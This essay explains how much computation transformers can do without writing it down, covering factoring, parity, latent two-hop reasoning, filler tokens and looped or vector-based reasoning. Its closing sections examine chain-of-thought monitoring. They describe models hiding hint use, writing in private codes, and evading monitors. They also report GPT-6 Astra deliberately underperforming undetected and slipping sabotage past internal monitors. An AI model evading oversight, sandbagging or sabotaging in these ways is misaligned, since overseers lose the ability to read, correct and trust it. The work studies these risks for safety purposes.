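The last two rows make a very optimistic assumption about how much computation each token accounts for. If each token recorded only one elementary operation, as in the construction with gates, the chains would be about 54 billion times as long.

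The operation count leaves out attention. Each new token can draw on every earlier one, so a long chain could get more computation out of each token. Even with this attention included, according to Merrill and Sabharwal, an ordinary computer can reproduce t written steps after a prompt of n tokens in time proportional to n² + t², ignoring logarithmic factors. If a chain of polynomial length could factor semiprimes, running the transformer would therefore be a polynomial-time factoring algorithm.

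A thousand copies of the model could divide up the primes and finish trial division about a thousand times sooner, but together they would write as many tokens as one copy working alone.

A model with access to a computer can write a factoring program and run it. This moves the work to another machine, which uses much less computation than a transformer writing out digits, but the program still has to carry out every step of the factoring algorithm.

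### Learning from written steps

Written steps in the training data can also help a network learn a task that it has the capacity to do in one pass. Parity is the standard example. The input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a particular subset of them. The network has to infer from examples which bits belong to the subset. After identifying them, it only has to count the −1s in the subset and check whether their number is even.

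Kim and Suzuki (2025), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that training on the final answers alone can fail. Training adjusts the weights using a gradient, which shows how the average error would change if each weight changed slightly. There are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 of 100 input bits, and the answers for any two of these subsets are uncorrelated over all inputs. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is correct, and a tiny inaccuracy in it is enough to hide the difference. In the worst case, a network trained for a polynomial number of steps does hardly better than guessing.

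The theorem assumes that the errors in the gradient hinder learning as much as possible. It also covers only methods that learn from the averaged error, so it does not apply to a program that treats the examples as a system of linear equations, which can find the subset quickly.

Intermediate steps also make the task easy for gradient training. For a subset of eight bits, the training data can include the products of four pairs of bits, the products of two pairs of those results, and finally the product of the last two. Each of the seven steps combines only two earlier values, so the network has to learn only which two. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single update of its weights if training supplies the correct earlier values at each step. Without those values, it can still learn in a logarithmic number of updates if it uses extra data to check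 its own steps.

Training on written steps helps only if someone can supply steps that the network can carry out. For parity, the person preparing the data knows the subset and can split the product into pairs. For factoring, a program can multiply random primes and write out trial division for as many products as training needs, but a network that learns to imitate these chains will write equally long ones. The person preparing the data also knows the primes and could shorten the chain by skipping to the line for 617, but the network would then be learning from a step that it has no way to work out for a new number.

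## How much can current models compute without writing it down?

Current models can often chain a few simple steps, such as two lookups or a short sum, without writing anything down. Their architecture in principle allows thousands of elementary operations in sequence between one token and the next, far more than experiments have found.

### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can complete without passing through an intermediate result that people can read. The first section gave some of these depths for Google's Gemma 3 models. To calculate them, Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points in the network as readable and look for the longest path that doesn't cross one. In a model that reasons in text, the marked points are the tokens, so the longest path is a single forward pass, however many tokens the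 model writes.

Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every operation may combine at most two numbers:

1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. This takes two steps.
2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies the four results by its own weights, which takes one step because the multiplications run side by side. Adding four numbers in pairs takes two more steps, and replacing negative results takes another, for a total of four.
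3. The output neuron multiplies and adds in the same way but keeps negative results, which takes three steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The exact depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Without the size limit, every network would count as shallow, because a huge lookup table could replace it.

For the largest Gemma 3 model and a text of T tokens, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T steps, so doubling T adds only 20.

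In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied an automatic version of their count to a design with 91 billion weights, about 11 billion of which are active for any one token. They got 4,096 steps, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones that use a similar amount of computation. But much of the difference is because their design has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. With 48 layers of the same kind, the count would be about 7,000 steps.

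Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues instead use a rule about how developers built the model. For tokens to count as readable, the model must first have learned to produce them by imitating text or other media that people understand. Developers must also not have added outputs that lack such a meaning, or retrained the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. A developer can check these conditions before training begins.

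They also allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which merges many small steps into one. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 steps to 1,954. In 22 of its 26 layers, attention reaches back at most 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 73 steps. The other four layers can attend to the whole text and take 79 steps each. Choosing the output token takes another 32 steps. The nine-step example shrinks to one step because it takes one number and returns one number.

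We therefore can't directly compare the two papers' counts, and neither count measures steps of reasoning in the everyday sense. Most of the 73 steps in a layer go into adding up long lists of numbers.

Some long chains of operations also contribute nothing to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a repetitive normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run takes about 100 steps, so together they add about 12,200 to the model's depth. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high count as a flaw in their definition.

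Depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights active per token. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

### Two lookups in one pass

To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model has to identify Stevie Wonder and then recall who his mother was. This is a two-hop question, and Stevie Wonder is the bridge between the hops. If the model has to answer immediately, it must do both lookups in a single pass, one after the other.

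A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both lookups, because the song and the mother's name may have appeared together in the training text, so that one lookup was enough. Failures can be more informative, provided the model knows both facts separately. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often fail in this situation. Even when they identify the bridge correctly, their higher layers often don't use it.

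One reason may be that the model identifies the bridge too late. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Biran and colleagues found the bridge in early layers and the second lookup in later ones. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The model presumably had the second fact in its weights but too few layers left to look it up.

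Models can't use the shortcut on invented facts, because their original training text can't have mentioned those facts together. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o can learn invented facts through fine-tuning, but they fail to combine two of them in one pass. They can succeed when one fact is invented and the other comes from their original training. These models can therefore do two-hop reasoning without writing out the intermediate step, and their failure with two invented facts may result more from fine-tuning than from the models' limited depth.

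The ability also seems to take a lot of training. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, followed by a question. The models didn't need to recall any facts. Transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about half the answers right, while guessing would get a third. Most of this small advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

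Small transformers can learn to do roughly one step per layer, but ordinary training doesn't favour it. Suppose an eight-layer network has to combine six rotations and flips of a triangle, where the order matters. If training at first scores only the final answer, the network can learn to compute the intermediate results in successive layers, and erasing one of them in the layer that uses it ruins the answer. If training scores every token from the start, the network also answers correctly, but no intermediate results appear in its activations, so it has probably memorised combinations of moves. Even the first kind of training works only for some random starting weights.

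In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) tested a wider range of reasoning by making the language of the answer depend on the solution to a problem. A prompt might ask for German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and for English if it is smaller, and then pose an unrelated question. The model has to make the comparison before it writes its first word. GPT-4.5, the best of the 18 models tested, chose the right language for 74.7% of the 4,000 prompts.

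The correct language for the answer was never English in these prompts. In a smaller control test, where it was always English, the models averaged 86.5%. This high average is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that ignored the condition and always answered in English would score 100% on the control. Hagendorff and Fabi, however, take the result as evidence that the models weren't relying on shortcuts.

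### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens are tokens placed between the question and the answer that carry no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. They give the network more positions to compute in. Unlike written reasoning steps, they can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, because they are the same whatever the network has computed.

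Filler therefore adds parallel work but hardly any serial depth. For the largest Gemma 3, lengthening a prompt from 100 to 400 tokens roughly quadruples the work, but by the formula above it adds only 40 steps to a serial-depth bound of about 11,450.

This extra work could help with factoring, because much of factoring can run in parallel. In principle, 128 dots after the number 526,301 are enough for trial division. Each position divides the number by a different prime, and the last position attends to the one where the remainder is zero. The hand-built transformer in an earlier section did the same with neurons instead of positions. Dots wouldn't make it feasible to factor long semiprimes, though. By the earlier estimate, a 250-digit number would need about three billion of them, even if the model used every operation as efficiently as a sieve program. Dots also wouldn't help much with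 a long time-lock puzzle, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

Repeating the question instead of adding dots also leaves the depth almost unchanged, but it lets the network use the whole question while processing the second copy.

According to Brauer and colleagues, replacing written reasoning with filler dots didn't help commercial models in 2023, and small transformers in a 2024 experiment learned to use the dots only after special training. Ryan Greenblatt later found that newer models benefit from filler, and from having the problem repeated, without such training. With 300 counting tokens as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34%.

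Brauer and colleagues measured the effect in open models on four kinds of problem:

- One fact and a number: what is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?
- Two facts: what is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon?
- A fact and a letter: what is the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana?
- Equations: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

The last problem needs no outside facts but has the longest chain: 51, 102, 81, 243, 164. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with one of the better fillers.

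| Problem | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fact and a number | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Two facts | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| A fact and a letter | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

Answering without written reasoning, Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, improved from 39% to 48% on two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so current models may do better.

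Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because those positions can't attend to the question that comes after them.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate activations into the tokens they most resemble, to see what happens at the dots. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 formed the equations' intermediate values one after another at the answer position, from lower layers to higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its solution, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote that value. We would expect this pattern if filler spreads a single pass over more positions without lengthening the chain of steps.

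The model's answer also depends on the activations at the dots. When Brauer and colleagues copied these activations from one set of equations into another, the first set's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place among the model's candidates. The copying changed the model's answer in 35% of cases, but the new answer matched the first set's answer in only 6%.

### Looped layers and reasoning in vectors

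A looped transformer's depth is its number of layers multiplied by the number of times it runs through them. It is not necessarily deeper than an ordinary transformer, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But a developer can make it deeper by adding rounds, without adding weights.

In one variant, earlier rounds can read activations that later rounds stored at previous positions. A result from the last round at one position can then enter the first round at the next, so the depth grows with every token.

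In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a token, which removes the readable step. Meta's experimental system Coconut works this way. After 1,000 such steps, the opaque depth is 1,000 times that of a single pass. For a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3, that would be almost 12 million operations in a row with nothing for a person to read.

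Like stored activations, the vectors give a model no private state unless something adds randomness. Without writing anything down, a model could use them to run Pollard's rho method on a given number, but not to pick two random primes.

Other designs also raise the bound. In networks that pass an unreadable memory from token to token, the depth can grow with the length of the text. If a model could store activations and reuse them in later conversations, the architecture would set no fixed limit. Memories kept as text and text messages between agents don't raise the bound.

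People may still be able to interpret some of these vectors. In a version of Llama 3.2 1B trained to reason in six vectors, two of them held the intermediate results of arithmetic problems. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then every member recruits 2 more. The third vector held 8 and the fifth held 16, which add up to the answer, 24. On a set of school maths problems, reasoning in vectors raised the model's accuracy from about 37% to 42%, the same as written reasoning.

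A model with extra depth may not learn to use it. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested two-hop questions whose bridge had not appeared in any two-hop training example. A standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built looped models that, before the second round, convert the bridge into a token embedding, the vector that represents a word when it enters the network. The second round can then use the bridge as if it had been in the prompt.

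Two of the three versions answered almost every question when the training loss covered only the answers. When the loss covered every token, as it normally does for language models, accuracy rose and later fell. The models could still recall both facts, but they could no longer do the second hop.

Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra's architecture. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In that case, Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

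### What has to appear in the text

If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass allows, a model that reasons in text has to write down some intermediate results. This gives overseers a reason to read chains of thought. Sheffield and colleagues argue that some harmful projects, such as secretly running an unauthorised copy of the model inside the company, require long planning in which each decision builds on earlier ones. A model with little opaque depth would have to do much of this planning in text.

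Nobody has proved that such projects need long serial reasoning, but complexity theory and experiments give the idea some support. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve certain general planning problems. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues, as reported by Brauer and colleagues, models struggled to evade monitors without significant help when the task required written reasoning.

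An overseer can't use the bound on serial steps to determine which tasks a model has to write out, because the bound is too loose. Models with thousands of available steps still fail questions that need only two lookups, so they can't use most of their depth for arbitrary reasoning. Better training could help them use more of it, so a task that a model can do only in writing today might later fit into one pass of the same architecture. The bound also doesn't limit parallel work such as trial division.

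Sheffield and colleagues therefore also recommend measuring what models can do without writing down their work. The results depend on how the experimenters draw out this ability, though. If they do too little, the model may perform worse than it could, and if they fine-tune it heavily, they may teach it something new.

A written step can also be misleading or unreadable. Brauer and colleagues cite tests by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models relied on hints in the prompt but, in some settings, mentioned them less than 20% of the time. Using a hint takes very little serial depth, so the model can do it without writing about it. Longer reasoning has to pass through the tokens, but the model could write it in a private code, or training could gradually garble it. Sheffield and colleagues still count garbled tokens as readable, because they want developers to be able to work out the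 serial depth before training.

Models can also produce filler themselves. When Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples with filler and told it not to reason in words, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 counting tokens, which a reader would see only as numbers in order, raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%.

Activations can sometimes reveal intermediate values that a model doesn't write down. Brauer and colleagues translated the activations at the filler positions into likely tokens and had another language model interpret them. Across the four kinds of problem, this recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the examples that the model had answered correctly. However, each problem had a clear number or name to find, and the tests didn't involve deliberate concealment.

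OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability, how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour, is lower for the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past the company's internal monitors.

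Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's technical report on Astra as finding that merely telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It concludes that the risk of evasion of monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which agrees with the argument from serial depth. These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

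It isn't clear whether greater depth caused the decline. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with that explanation. But Astra's better control over its writing could have the same effect without any added depth, because a model can leave out of the text any step it can compute in a single forward pass.
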